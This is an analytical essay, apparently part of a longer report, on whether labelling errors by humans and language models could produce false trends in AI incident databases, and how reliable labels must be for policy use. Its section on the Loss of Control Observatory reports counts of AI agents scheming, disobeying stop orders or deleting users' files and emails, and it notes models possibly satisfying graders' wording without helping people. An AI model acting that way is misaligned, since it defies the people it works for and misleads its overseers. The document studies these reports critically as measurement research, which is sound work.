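The widening largely disappeared with medical images. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices and medical professionals looked for abnormal blood cells. When these cells were rare, both groups became more cautious if they got feedback and changed little or not at all if they didn't. The paper's review of earlier work concludes that widening is weaker and less consistent than the opposite effect, and that it is most reliable when people get no feedback, don't know how common the target is and have no clear standard for recognising it.

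Some attempts to find the effect have failed outright:

- McDonagh and Sweeny (2025), in *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes in the prevalence*, varied the share of angry faces between 25% and 75% in three experiments. People's bias towards seeing anger did not change, even when the researchers told them the share in advance.
- Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, tested 201 women on a study of body size that had originally had 419. It found no significant effect. The replicators blame the design, which showed too few of the ambiguous bodies, and don't regard the result as strong evidence against the original.
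- On FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page proposing further replications, a researcher wrote in March 2026 that the first dot experiment's results could be reproduced from its data, but that a student's attempt with new online participants had failed. The comment gives no sample size.

The online experiment in 2021 succeeded, so working online doesn't by itself explain the student's failure. On balance, the effect seems real for vague categories, but it depends on conditions that an incident project only partly meets. Annotators rarely learn the correct label, and "severe" is vague enough. However, they often know roughly how common each category is, and their written definitions give them a firmer standard than "blue". The changes in prevalence in the laboratory were also extreme. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of the more cautious response,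 found that the response grew roughly in proportion to the change in prevalence. If widening works similarly, a fall from 10% to 8% in a year would shift judgements far less than a fall from 50% to 6%. No experiment has measured either response in people labelling AI incidents.

### Do language models have the same problem?

Whether a change in labelling creates a trend depends partly on how the annotators receive the incidents. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a very small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network showed the reverse of Levari's effect, recognising only 61% of the items in the rare category. However, it learned from correct labels and has little in common with a large language model reading news reports.

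Language models that judge many items in one prompt seem to compare them with each other. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accept or reject the same 30 research proposals 200 times, in random order. The model accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those just after an acceptance. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed a similar pattern. This resembles the human effect, in that an item looks better after a bad one. It suggests that a model might rate a borderline incident as more severe when the incidents around it are mild.

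*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) found that verdicts changed with the order of the items, their position in the prompt and the choice of the other items. After a majority vote over nine different orders, 52% to 60% of the changed verdicts remained. Reordering cannot remove the influence of the other items in the prompt. This influence is the most likely of the three to create a trend, because a batch of incidents from 2026 differs from a batch from 2020.

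Xie and Alanwar recommend giving a model ambiguous items one at a time. The MIT tracker already handles each incident in separate calls, so a run of mild incidents cannot make the next one look worse.

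## Do published AI trend claims survive these errors?

One way to test a published trend is to assume that nothing really changed and work out how large the labelling errors would have to be to produce it. If they would have to be implausibly large, labelling error can't explain the trend, though changes in reporting or use may still make it misleading.

### The total number of incidents

Booth wrote in January 2026 that reports of AI incidents had risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. At that rate, the 2024 figure is 2.25 times the 2022 figure. The numbers come from the AI Incident Database, which has since reached Incident 1697.

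The total depends on which events the editors label as incidents. If the real number of incidents had not changed between 2022 and 2024, 56% of the 2024 entries would have to be mistakes or duplicates, while every 2022 entry was correct. Or the editors would have to have rejected 56% of the genuine incidents they saw in 2022 and none in 2024. No one has published a test of how consistently they apply their definition, but an error of that size is hard to believe.

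The total is still a poor measure of harm. Two sets of fake airport videos about voters in Kosovo count as two incidents, while the moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users by mistake counts as one. Annual totals also keep changing after the year ends. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton listed as added between May and July 2026, at least 37 happened in 2025 and at least ten before that.

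Changes in reporting or use could easily produce the whole rise. The count would grow 2.25-fold if journalists covered 2.25 times as large a share of AI harms, or if people used AI 2.25 times as much and it stayed equally dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million to 300 million during 2024, much faster than incidents did. Atherton told Booth that news is still one of the best public sources on AI harms and captures only a fraction of them. This is a good reason to think the totals are too low, but that fraction may also have changed from year to year.

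### Malicious use up eightfold

Booth's article also used the MIT tracker's labels to compare kinds of harm. Reports of malicious actors using AI, particularly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of misinformation and discrimination had fallen in 2025. These figures depend on the risk domain that a language model assigned to each incident. Booth noted that the approach had "yet to be fully validated". In the pilot that followed, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that most models came close to the human baseline when labelling risk domain, but the pilot covered only ten incidents.

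Even much less accurate labels than that would not explain the eightfold rise in malicious use. If incidents continued at the same pace in the last two months of 2025, the database's total for that year was at least 2.7 times its 2022 total. For malicious use to have grown only as fast as the database, about two thirds of the 2025 malicious-use labels would have to be wrong and all of the 2022 ones right.

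The false alarm rate needed to produce this increase depends on how common the category was. If the model classified half of the 2025 incidents as malicious, the share in 2022 would have been about 17%. To create that difference, the model would have had to misclassify 40% of the other incidents as malicious in 2025 and none in 2022. A constant false alarm rate would have made the real growth look smaller.

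Other labels moved in the same direction. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents that someone caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Recognising a deepfake is usually easier than choosing between risk domains. The same model probably assigned these labels too, so they are not fully independent evidence, but to produce a false trend it would have to make several different mistakes that all happened to agree.

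Labelling error therefore can't plausibly explain the database's shift towards malicious use. Reporting bias might explain part of it, since deepfakes make good news stories and editors search for them. It is also unclear whether the risk to any one person has grown. Mengesha and colleagues, including the tracker's creator, Simon Mylius, tried to work out whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to people's exposure to them. They judged the trend unclassifiable because scammers don't announce their attempts and failed attempts go unreported.

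### The reported falls in misinformation and discrimination

The two falls are much less certain, partly because Booth doesn't give their size. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the number of incidents in each domain in the tracker's June 2026 data. The model put 567 of the 1,498 incidents under malicious actors, 243 under discrimination and toxicity, and 196 under misinformation.

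A fake political video can belong under misinformation because it is false, or under malicious actors because someone made it to deceive voters. If the model had moved just 5% of the malicious-actor incidents into misinformation, that smaller category would have grown by about 14%. A slight change in how the model classifies such videos, or in how many there are, could therefore turn a modest fall in misinformation into a rise. With categories this small, a fall from 50 incidents one year to 40 the next could also easily happen by chance, even with perfect labels.

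The tracker's website seems to contradict the fall in misinformation. MIT AI Risk Initiative reports a clear year-on-year rise since 2022 in the *share* of incidents involving "false or misleading information", which is one part of the misinformation domain. If that rise includes 2025, when total incidents also rose, the number of these incidents must have risen too. Misinformation as a whole could then have fallen only if the rest of the domain shrank by more than this part grew. But the two claims may be based on different versions of the data.

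Late additions also make both falls less certain. In the summer of 2026, editors were still adding incidents from 2025, so a category that looked smaller in January may have caught up by then.

### "Unacceptable" incidents at 4%

According to the tracker's website, the proportion of incidents at the EU AI Act's highest risk level, "unacceptable", "has increased each year since 2022" and reached 4% in 2025.

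Very small errors could produce that figure. If 1% of incidents truly belong at this level and the model finds all of them, a false alarm rate of 3% gives:

observed share = 1% + (3% × 99%) = 4%

In a year with 400 incidents, 4 of the 16 labelled "unacceptable" would be correct and 12 would be mistakes. A constant false alarm rate of 3% would have put every year near 4%, so the rate would have to grow to create a rise in the chart. If it went from 0 in 2022 to 1%, 2% and then 3% in the following years, the chart would show 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% even though the true share stayed at 1%.

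The shift towards malicious use could have produced such an increase without any change in the model. The Act bans certain manipulative and deceptive uses of AI, so a model might wrongly classify some deepfake scams as unacceptable. Suppose it made this mistake for 6% of malicious-use incidents and no others, and the true share of unacceptable incidents stayed at 1%. If malicious use grew from 17% to 50% of the database, the observed share would rise from 2% to 4%.

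The MIT pilot can't rule this out. Sonnet 4, which produced the published labels, was not one of the four models that scored below chance on risk levels, and underestimates outnumbered overestimates overall. But any mistake that puts an incident at the top level is an overestimate, and ten incidents are far too few to measure how often such mistakes happen. Even a model that raised no false alarms in ten attempts could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

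The best argument for the claim is that the share rose every year, which four yearly figures in random order would do only once in 24 times. However, the tracker follows more than 30 domains, subdomains and risk levels, so one or two of them would probably show an unbroken rise by chance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative itself calls the risk level the clearest weak spot. Until it has relabelled the archive as planned, the rise to 4% is not good evidence that unacceptable uses of AI have become more common, even among reported incidents.

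### Scheming on X

The Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X, rather than news reports, for evidence of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its user or developer. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, runs the observatory with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that the observatory found 65 incidents between 12 October and 12 November 2025 and 319 between 9 February and 12 March 2026, a 4.9-fold increase.

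The researchers collected 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, removed about 95% of these. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence.

Only posts that scored at least 5 counted. A score of 4 means the behaviour is unusual, but the evidence is incomplete, the context is unclear or innocent explanations remain plausible. A 5 means scheming or something related to it is the more plausible explanation, even if the evidence is partial or the behaviour is minor. An incident needs to show either disobedience or concealment, so an agent that openly ignores an order to stop can qualify. The model gave 895 posts a score of 5 or higher, and the researchers merged these into 698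 separate incidents.

For comparison, the researchers counted the posts that passed the first model's screening. These rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 in the first month to 53,449 in the last. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore can't account for the whole increase in incidents.

If the ratio of incidents to screened posts had stayed the same, the last month would have had about 112 incidents instead of 319. For errors to explain the other 207, about two thirds of the month's incidents would have to be false, much the same proportion as for malicious use. But scheming is so rare among the posts that this would happen if the model mistakenly gave a score of 5 to just one more post in every 260.

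A constant false alarm rate could not have produced this rise in incidents. Even if every incident had been a false alarm, a constant rate would have meant only a 1.7-fold rise, in line with the growth in posts. A switch of model doesn't explain it either, because Opus 4.6 scored the posts from all five months. For false alarms to explain the rise, the posts themselves would have had to become easier to mistake for scheming.

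The false alarm rate may have risen. In those months, companies released several models that were better at acting on their own, and the agent software OpenClaw appeared. When an agent deletes a user's files, it may be evading an instruction or may have misunderstood it. The researchers told Opus 4.6 to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they acknowledge that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is blurred. If Opus 4.6 mistakes malfunctions for scheming more often than it mistakes jokes or complaints for scheming, a growing proportion of malfunctions would raise its false alarm rate. The chart would then show a real increase in agents that go wrong, but mislabel it as an increase in scheming.

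### How well did the researchers check the scores?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two experts score 52 posts independently. The weighted kappa between the experts was 0.70, much higher than the 0.31 for severity in the MIT pilot. Of nine models, Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77, and was the most consistent when it scored the same posts again.

This agreement is good evidence that the model can tell strong cases from weak ones, but weaker evidence about the trend. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include every kind of behaviour they had found, whereas fewer than 1% of screened posts count as incidents. A sample of 52 is also too small to detect one extra mistake in 260. The kappa measures agreement across the whole scale, while the trend depends on which posts score at least 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so lowering those scores by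 one point would remove about three quarters of the total. People mostly read the highest-scoring incidents and examples of particular behaviours, so many of the 516 may have had no human check. Monthly counts of the 182 incidents that scored 6 or higher would be a useful test of the trend, because they depend less on the cutoff at 5.

Duplicates are a smaller concern. The researchers merged 112 posts about an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails into one incident. They also counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although two seem to be later reports of events already among the five and one was a round-up of several failures. Such mistakes could add a few incidents to the total, but not 207.

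Changes in reporting could matter more. The email story dates from 23 February 2026, within the final month, and may have encouraged other users to post similar experiences. The researchers don't claim that AI systems became more inclined to scheme. They list better models, wider use of agents and changes in reporting as other possible causes, and say their method can't separate them. They defend the method by comparing it to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. No single report is fully reliable, but a sudden increase can show regulators where to investigate.

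### The figures for July 2026

The observatory's next widely reported figures appeared in August. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 1,664 incidents for the year so far, with 306 in July, up from 158 in June. Press reports emphasised this increase, as in The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

July had about 9.9 incidents a day, close to the 10.0 in the last month covered by *Scheming in the wild*. If the observatory's method stayed the same, July was no worse than February and March, and June was comparatively quiet. If the observatory screened about 53,000 posts a month, as in the earlier study, false alarms on an extra 0.3% of them would also be enough to produce the rise from June.

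Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory also said a growing proportion of incidents were more severe because of the degree of deception or misalignment involved, but it gives no percentages. In *Scheming in the wild*, the researchers warn that their scores are meant to help decide which posts to investigate, not to provide an absolute measure of severity. A post can move from 5 to 6 because its screenshot is clearer, even if the behaviour is no worse. In the original data, 26% of incidents scored above 5. If the model had raised a tenth of the 5s by one point, that share would have been 33%.

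A separate scale for the harm caused would better support a claim about severity, if annotators could apply it consistently. The observatory stressed that most incidents did no significant harm. It also argued that its count is probably too low, because a user has to notice an incident and post about it on X. As with the AIID, an undercount supports a higher total but not a particular trend.

Reports of these trends can be recorded as incidents in another database. The OECD's monitor classified news that AI systems were increasingly ignoring instructions as an incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). It later added an entry for the July figures, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

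### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion about chatbots and self-harm. In their study, the share of bad responses fell from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025. Their statistical model gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating" (use rose while harm per use fell), 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

Among the simulated outcomes that the model could classify, 86% were "mitigating", which is stronger evidence of improvement than the 58.6% may suggest. The researchers assumed that each estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of use by a factor of 1.5. A direct calculation from those assumptions gives about an 84% probability that the rate of bad responses fell. However, the factors are rough judgements, not measured rates of labelling error.

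The estimate depends heavily on labels from OpenAI. The researchers applied the company's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to both years and to all chatbots, so the growth in relevant conversations reflects only growth in users. They derived the fall in the rate of bad responses from OpenAI's assessments of successive models on difficult conversations. Their rate is 60% until July 2025, 20% after GPT-5 replaced the older model in August, and 8% after an update in October.

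If the true rate of bad responses had been 60% in both years, OpenAI's graders would have had to miss 44% of the bad responses in 2025 but none in 2024. If it had been 33% in both years, they would have had to mark 40% of the good responses as bad in 2024 and none in 2025. The clinicians who reviewed OpenAI's models disagreed on about a quarter of responses, but ordinary disagreement would affect old and new models alike. Only a strong bias in favour of the newer models could produce the measured fall. That is possible because a company may train a model to meet the same written standard that its graders apply, and the model may then meet the wording of the standard without helping people more.

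Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out. That argument holds fairly well here because bad responses are common enough that false alarms matter less. News coverage also hardly affects the estimate.

Applying OpenAI's figures to other companies is riskier, because OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. But even if other chatbots made up 40% of use in 2025 and didn't improve at all, the overall rate would still have fallen from 60% to 44%. The early-2024 starting point is harder to defend, because OpenAI published no comparable figures for models older than GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. The claim that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore credible for ChatGPT since mid-2025, but more speculative for chatbots as a whole since the start of 2024.

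### Ranking the claims

The table ranks the claims by how well they withstand labelling error, based on how much error it would take to overturn them and how well the labels did in tests. If the table ranked them by what they show about danger, the self-harm estimate would come first, because it is the only one that compares harm with use, and the total number of incidents would drop well down the list.

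| Claim | Labelling error that could produce it | Does it withstand labelling error? | Main weakness apart from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use rose eightfold from 2022 to 2025 | Two thirds of the 2025 labels wrong, none in 2022 | Almost certainly | Press interest in deepfakes and scams |
| Total incidents rose 2.25-fold from 2022 to 2024 | 56% of the 2024 entries wrong, none in 2022 | Almost certainly | More press coverage and wider use of AI |
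| Bad chatbot responses about self-harm fell from 60% to 33% | 44% of bad responses missed in 2025, none in 2024 | Probably | One company's figures stand for all chatbots |
| Scheming-related incidents rose 4.9-fold, posts only 1.7-fold | False alarms on one more post in 260 | Uncertain | More agents in use and more people posting about them |
| Misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025 | A few per cent of incidents moved between domains | Doubtful | Late additions to the 2025 figures |
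| "Unacceptable" incidents rose to 4% | A false alarm rate that grew to 3% | No | Changes in which incidents the press covers |
| Scheming-related incidents became more severe | One point added to a tenth of borderline scores | No | Clearer screenshots |

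## How reliable must labels be before a trend can guide a decision?

How reliable labels need to be depends on how they will be used. A regulator could have good reason to investigate the rise in reports of scheming even though labelling error might explain part of it. The same data would be too weak to show that a law against deceptive AI systems had failed. But most researchers judge labels by comparing an agreement score with a fixed cut-off, and the usual cut-offs are more than 40 years old.

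### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often describe kappa values with words such as "fair" and "substantial", which come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), a paper on general statistical methods. Landis and Koch illustrated their methods with earlier diagnoses by two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who had both classified the same 218 patients on a four-step scale from "certain" to "doubtful" or no multiple sclerosis. To keep their wording consistent, they named six ranges of kappa: poor (below 0), slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example.

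Agreement can be called "fair" even when raters agree on fewer than half the cases. In the example, the neurologists gave the same diagnosis to 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The kappas for the two groups are about 0.21 and 0.30, and both count as "fair". The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses the same word for its reviewers' agreement on severity.

The original investigators wanted to compare the two cities, which raises the same problem as comparing two years. The table shows the share of patients diagnosed as "certain".

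| Who made the diagnosis | Winnipeg patients | New Orleans patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans neurologist | 30% | 12% | 2.5 |
| Winnipeg neurologist | 56% | 16% | 3.5 |
| Each city's own neurologist | 56% | 12% | 4.9 |

If each neurologist had seen only local patients, cases diagnosed as "certain" would have seemed almost five times as common in Winnipeg. In either neurologist's ratings of both groups, the difference was much smaller. Landis and Koch found a statistically significant difference in how strict the two neurologists were. They tested for this separately from kappa, a step people skip when they only look up a kappa on Landis and Koch's scale.

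The other common cut-offs are Krippendorff's, 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, where he remarked that, in content analysis practice, correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" if reliability is lower than that. His argument assumed that disagreements were random errors, which hide real relationships. He advised analysts to check the disagreements for patterns that could create a false relationship.

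Krippendorff's advice became firmer in later editions. According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual for text-analysis software, he recommended in 2019 aiming for an alpha of 1, usually accepting 0.80 or more and rejecting anything below 0.667. The manual adds that the standard should be stricter if a result could put someone's life at risk.

Krippendorff also sets conditions for the test itself in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*: annotators must work separately, use only the written instructions and be replaceable by other qualified people. He treats agreement between annotators as stronger evidence than one annotator's consistency over time, because annotators who contradict themselves will also contradict each other. This reasoning does not hold when a whole team changes its standard between years.

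### The cut-offs in use

In their child-safety study, Jiao and colleagues followed Krippendorff's cut-offs and called their findings about failure modes provisional. They still reported that violations of contextual norms peaked in 2024 and 2025, and they based several policy recommendations on the failure-mode counts.

One recommendation concerns AI images of real people. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, and the most common failure modes were violations of contextual norms (138), malicious use (100) and non-compliance with rules (78). Jiao and colleagues conclude that controls on misuse alone would miss most of these incidents. This conclusion is safer than the word "provisional" suggests. The coders often confused norm violations with non-compliance, but neither is misuse, so swapping those labels would not change the conclusion.

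A claim that norm violations had grown faster than non-compliance would be much weaker, because it would depend on the distinction that the coders found difficult. Both claims rely on labels with the same alpha of 0.67, so a policymaker who knows only that score cannot tell which claim to trust.

### Why one number doesn't fit every use

Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to show that the pattern of disagreement can matter more than its amount. They created 3,000 items with known correct labels, then added errors to imitate human annotators. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the labels with errors and the correct ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of error, with kappas from 0 to 1.

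When the annotators' mistakes were random, the network learned to ignore them, even when kappa was low. The usual test, which compares the network's predictions with the annotators' labels, underestimated how well it predicted the correct labels. But when the annotators overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too, and the test counted these shared mistakes as correct. Where the real relationship was weak, the results could look too good even when kappa was above 0.80.

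Reidsma and Carletta's objection, which they made about machine learning, also applies to trends, because a kappa cut-off of 0.80 can admit a false trend and exclude a real one. In the earlier example in which the pool of raters changed, kappa was 0.81 in one year and 0.82 in the next, yet the whole 23% rise was false. Two annotators who each find only 34% of severe incidents and raise no false alarms have a kappa of just 0.32, but their labels correctly show a doubling.

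A fixed cut-off is also harder to meet for a rare category. To reach a kappa of 0.80, two annotators need 90% raw agreement when half of all incidents are severe, but 96.4% when a tenth are.

How reliable labels must be also depends on the amount of data and the strength of the correlation. In *Statistical Power in Content Analysis Designs*, Geiß (2021) simulated studies that test for a correlation in hand-coded data, varying both factors and what coders do when they are unsure. A small sample or a weak correlation can require agreement above 0.80, while with a large sample or a strong correlation, agreement below 0.667 may be enough. The conventional cut-offs gave acceptable error rates for most of the common combinations in between.

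### The case for keeping a convention

Geiß's results partly support the cut-offs by showing that they suit many ordinary studies. The cut-offs are also simple to apply, because a reader does not need to know the true share of severe incidents or how serious a mistake would be, both of which are usually unknown.

A conventional cut-off, known beforehand, also stops researchers from choosing a standard to fit their results. A team that measures an alpha of 0.62 and only then decides how much agreement its study needed can probably find a reason why 0.62 was enough.

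Researchers can still influence the score. They can test agreement on a balanced sample, pool difficult ratings with easy ones, or report Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88 for one set of labels with a kappa of 0.44. Applying the cut-offs strictly would rule out most current work on severity. Of the 14 scores listed earlier for people judging AI incidents or imagined harms, only three reach 0.80, and seven are below 0.667, including every score for severity.

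The conventions are worth keeping as a first check on whether annotators understand a category in the same way, provided researchers choose the coefficient and the sample in advance. Passing this check shouldn't be enough to establish a trend. Some unreliable labels still preserve a trend, so researchers should examine the errors when a category fails the check.

### How many more incidents do unreliable labels require?

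With constant error, unreliable labels mainly make a real change harder to detect, because labelling errors shrink it by a factor of J. They also alter the random variation in the observed share, which depends on observed share × (1 − observed share). The number of incidents needed is proportional to this variation and to 1/J². Compared with perfect labels, the requirement is therefore multiplied by:

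[observed share × (1 − observed share)] ÷ [J² × true share × (1 − true share)] = 1/kappa

This multiple is the reciprocal of the earlier formula for kappa, so it is about 3.2 at a kappa of 0.31. It applies to small changes in a yes/no label when annotators have the same error rates and err independently.

*Enhancing Replicability and Reproducibility in Observational-Coding Research* uses the reliability of coders to calculate how many participants a study needs to detect a correlation. In its example, a study with two coders needs about 158 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. With perfectly reliable measurements, about 85 would be enough.

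The table gives the number of incidents needed *each year* for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

| True share of severe incidents | Perfect labels | Sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 10% to 20% | 200 | 520 |
| Rises from 10% to 12% | 3,800 | 11,700 |

The multiples here are 2.6 and 3.0, slightly below 3.2, because kappa rises as severe incidents become more common. A database that adds 400 incidents a year would almost certainly reveal the doubling with perfect labels, but would have only about a 70% chance with these labels. It would be far too small to detect the rise to 12% reliably, even with perfect labels.

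Under this rule, a kappa of 0.80, the conventional cut-off for firm conclusions, requires 1.25 times as many incidents as perfect labels. A kappa of 0.667, the cut-off for tentative conclusions, requires 1.5 times as many. With constant error, labels at the lower cut-off therefore need a fifth more incidents than labels at the higher one. If annotators share mistakes, the rule underestimates the number of incidents needed.

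### When more incidents don't help

A larger database can't correct for a change in how annotators label incidents, and it can make the resulting false trend more convincing. Suppose the true share stays at 10% but specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.89, which raises the observed share from 17.0% to 17.9%. That increase would be statistically significant about one time in 12 with 1,000 incidents a year, but about five times in six with 30,000.

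Whether a trend can guide a decision depends on how far the error rates could plausibly have moved. Suppose sensitivity could have changed by 10 percentage points and specificity by 2. With a true share of 10%, the earlier formula for changing error gives a largest false change of (0.10 × 10) + (0.90 × 2) = 2.8 points. Chance adds a margin of about 3.5 points if the database has 1,000 incidents a year, for a total of about 6.3. An observed rise from 17% to 24% exceeds that total, so it is good evidence of a real increase, but a rise from 17% to 20% is not, because changing error and chance could together account for it.

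Mengesha and colleagues use a similar rule of thumb for their own estimates: a change should be at least as large as the uncertainty around it. If experts can't narrow the plausible values to within a factor of 100, the researchers give no estimate.

### How sure does a decision-maker need to be?

Even a careful analysis will usually leave some doubt about whether a trend is real. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Acting makes sense when the probability that the trend is real is higher than:

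cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If ignoring a real increase would do ten times as much damage as investigating a false one, an investigation is worthwhile when the probability that the increase is real is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If acting on a false trend would do nine times as much damage as missing a real one, it is 90%. People can often tell which mistake would be worse, though they can seldom put exact figures on the damage.

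The table applies this reasoning to four uses of harm labels.

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Evidence on labels that it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting an investigation | Staff time | A growing harm continues unexamined | A human check of a small random sample of the incidents behind the rise |
| Ranking priorities | Money goes to a smaller problem | A larger problem has to wait | Evidence of which categories annotators confuse, and a gap too large for that confusion to explain |
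| Triggering a legal duty | Unnecessary reports and possibly penalties | Authorities don't learn of a serious harm | Sensitivity and specificity for single incidents, tested close to the legal threshold |
| Judging whether a law worked | An ineffective law stays in place | Legislators repeal a useful law | Error rates for the periods before and after the law, with any possible change smaller than the law's expected effect |

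These four requirements for labels are inferences from the consequences of the mistakes and from the calculations above, since no statute or published framework sets them. Mengesha and colleagues do, however, recommend responses to particular trends. For example, they recommend more monitoring, an investigation of the causes and possibly regulation if both exposure and harm per use are rising, and continued monitoring if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling.

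Deciding to investigate a trend requires the least evidence. In the scheming study, about two thirds of the final month's incidents would have to be false for labelling error to explain the rise. Suppose someone read a random 30 of that month's incidents and judged 5 to be false. The 95% confidence interval for the share of false incidents would extend only to about 34%, well below two thirds. A few hours of reading would then be enough to justify an investigation, even without a kappa.

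Relying on a ranking requires evidence about how often incidents labelled as one category belong in another. In the MIT tracker's June 2026 data, the discrimination and toxicity category (243 incidents) would fall below misinformation (196) if 24 of its incidents, about a tenth, belonged under misinformation. The malicious-actor category (567) would lose first place to discrimination and toxicity only if about 29% of its incidents belonged there. The same labels may therefore be good enough to identify the largest category but not the second largest.

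### Legal duties depend on single incidents

Incident-reporting laws usually apply to one event at a time, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out as they can in a total. In the running example, a duty to report severe incidents would lead to 170 reports from 1,000 incidents, and 90 of those reports would be unnecessary. Twenty severe incidents would go unreported, and a larger database would not help the people harmed in them.

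*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the triggers in two laws as they stood in April 2026. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to a person's health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced models and defines "critical safety incidents". One of its thresholds is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. New York has a similar law that applies from 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

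The two laws create different labelling problems. Annotators will usually agree on whether more than 50 people died or suffered serious injuries, if the facts are available. But such a high threshold leaves out many harms most people would call serious, such as Gomez and colleagues' example of a cyberattack that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The EU definition can cover a wider range of harms, but it gives developers no measure of when harm to health becomes "serious". To apply the part on fundamental rights, someone would first have to list the relevant obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in a developer's data.

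The EU's rules for digital failures at financial firms use several measurable thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours and losses above €100,000. These thresholds reduce the need to judge severity. The rules also require firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause, so annotators must agree on the cause.

### One point on a severity scale

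Gomez and colleagues designed a framework for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order: whether AI helped cause the incident, whether the incident is outside the framework's scope, whether it needs immediate escalation, whether it belongs to a pattern, what harm occurred and how severe it was, whether it could spread across borders, whether the damage is irreversible, and whether it was a revealing near miss. The possible outcomes are "escalate", "alert" and "discard".

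The researchers applied the framework to ten cases. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The discarded cases included an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

Two of the escalated cases depended on a single level of severity. They were the sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, and psychological harm among chatbot users. An incident must reach Level 4 on a five-level scale to pass the severity gate, but under the scale's written descriptions neither case exceeded Level 3 in any single category of harm. The researchers escalated both because, in each case, they treated many smaller harms as one incident and judged the combined severity to be higher.

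That judgement is reasonable, but another assessor could apply the written scale more literally and stop at Level 3. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that assessors might resolve such cases differently, and report no test of agreement. The MIT pilot's weighted kappa of 0.31 suggests that a gate between Levels 3 and 4 could give inconsistent results. A proper test of the framework would have several assessors separately judge the same borderline incidents, since agreement on obvious cases would be little evidence that the gate is reliable.

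The framework avoids this problem for some dangers by requiring immediate escalation before anyone rates the harm. These dangers include an AI system's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and a developer's loss of control over a model. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require even a single case of smallpox to be reported. In the tests by Mengesha and colleagues, people agreed well on whether a specified harmful event had occurred, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.87. A legal trigger based on an event may therefore work even if severity labels are less reliable, though annotators would still have to recognise the event, and "loss of control" may be nearly as hard to define as severe harm.

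### When the trend itself is the trigger

Some harms have no clear beginning and affect many people slightly, so a law based on separate incidents may never apply to them. For these harms, Gomez and colleagues propose copying a method from finance. Banks expect some losses from fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. Similarly, an AI company could have to report when the share of users with signs of a mental health crisis rose well above its normal level.

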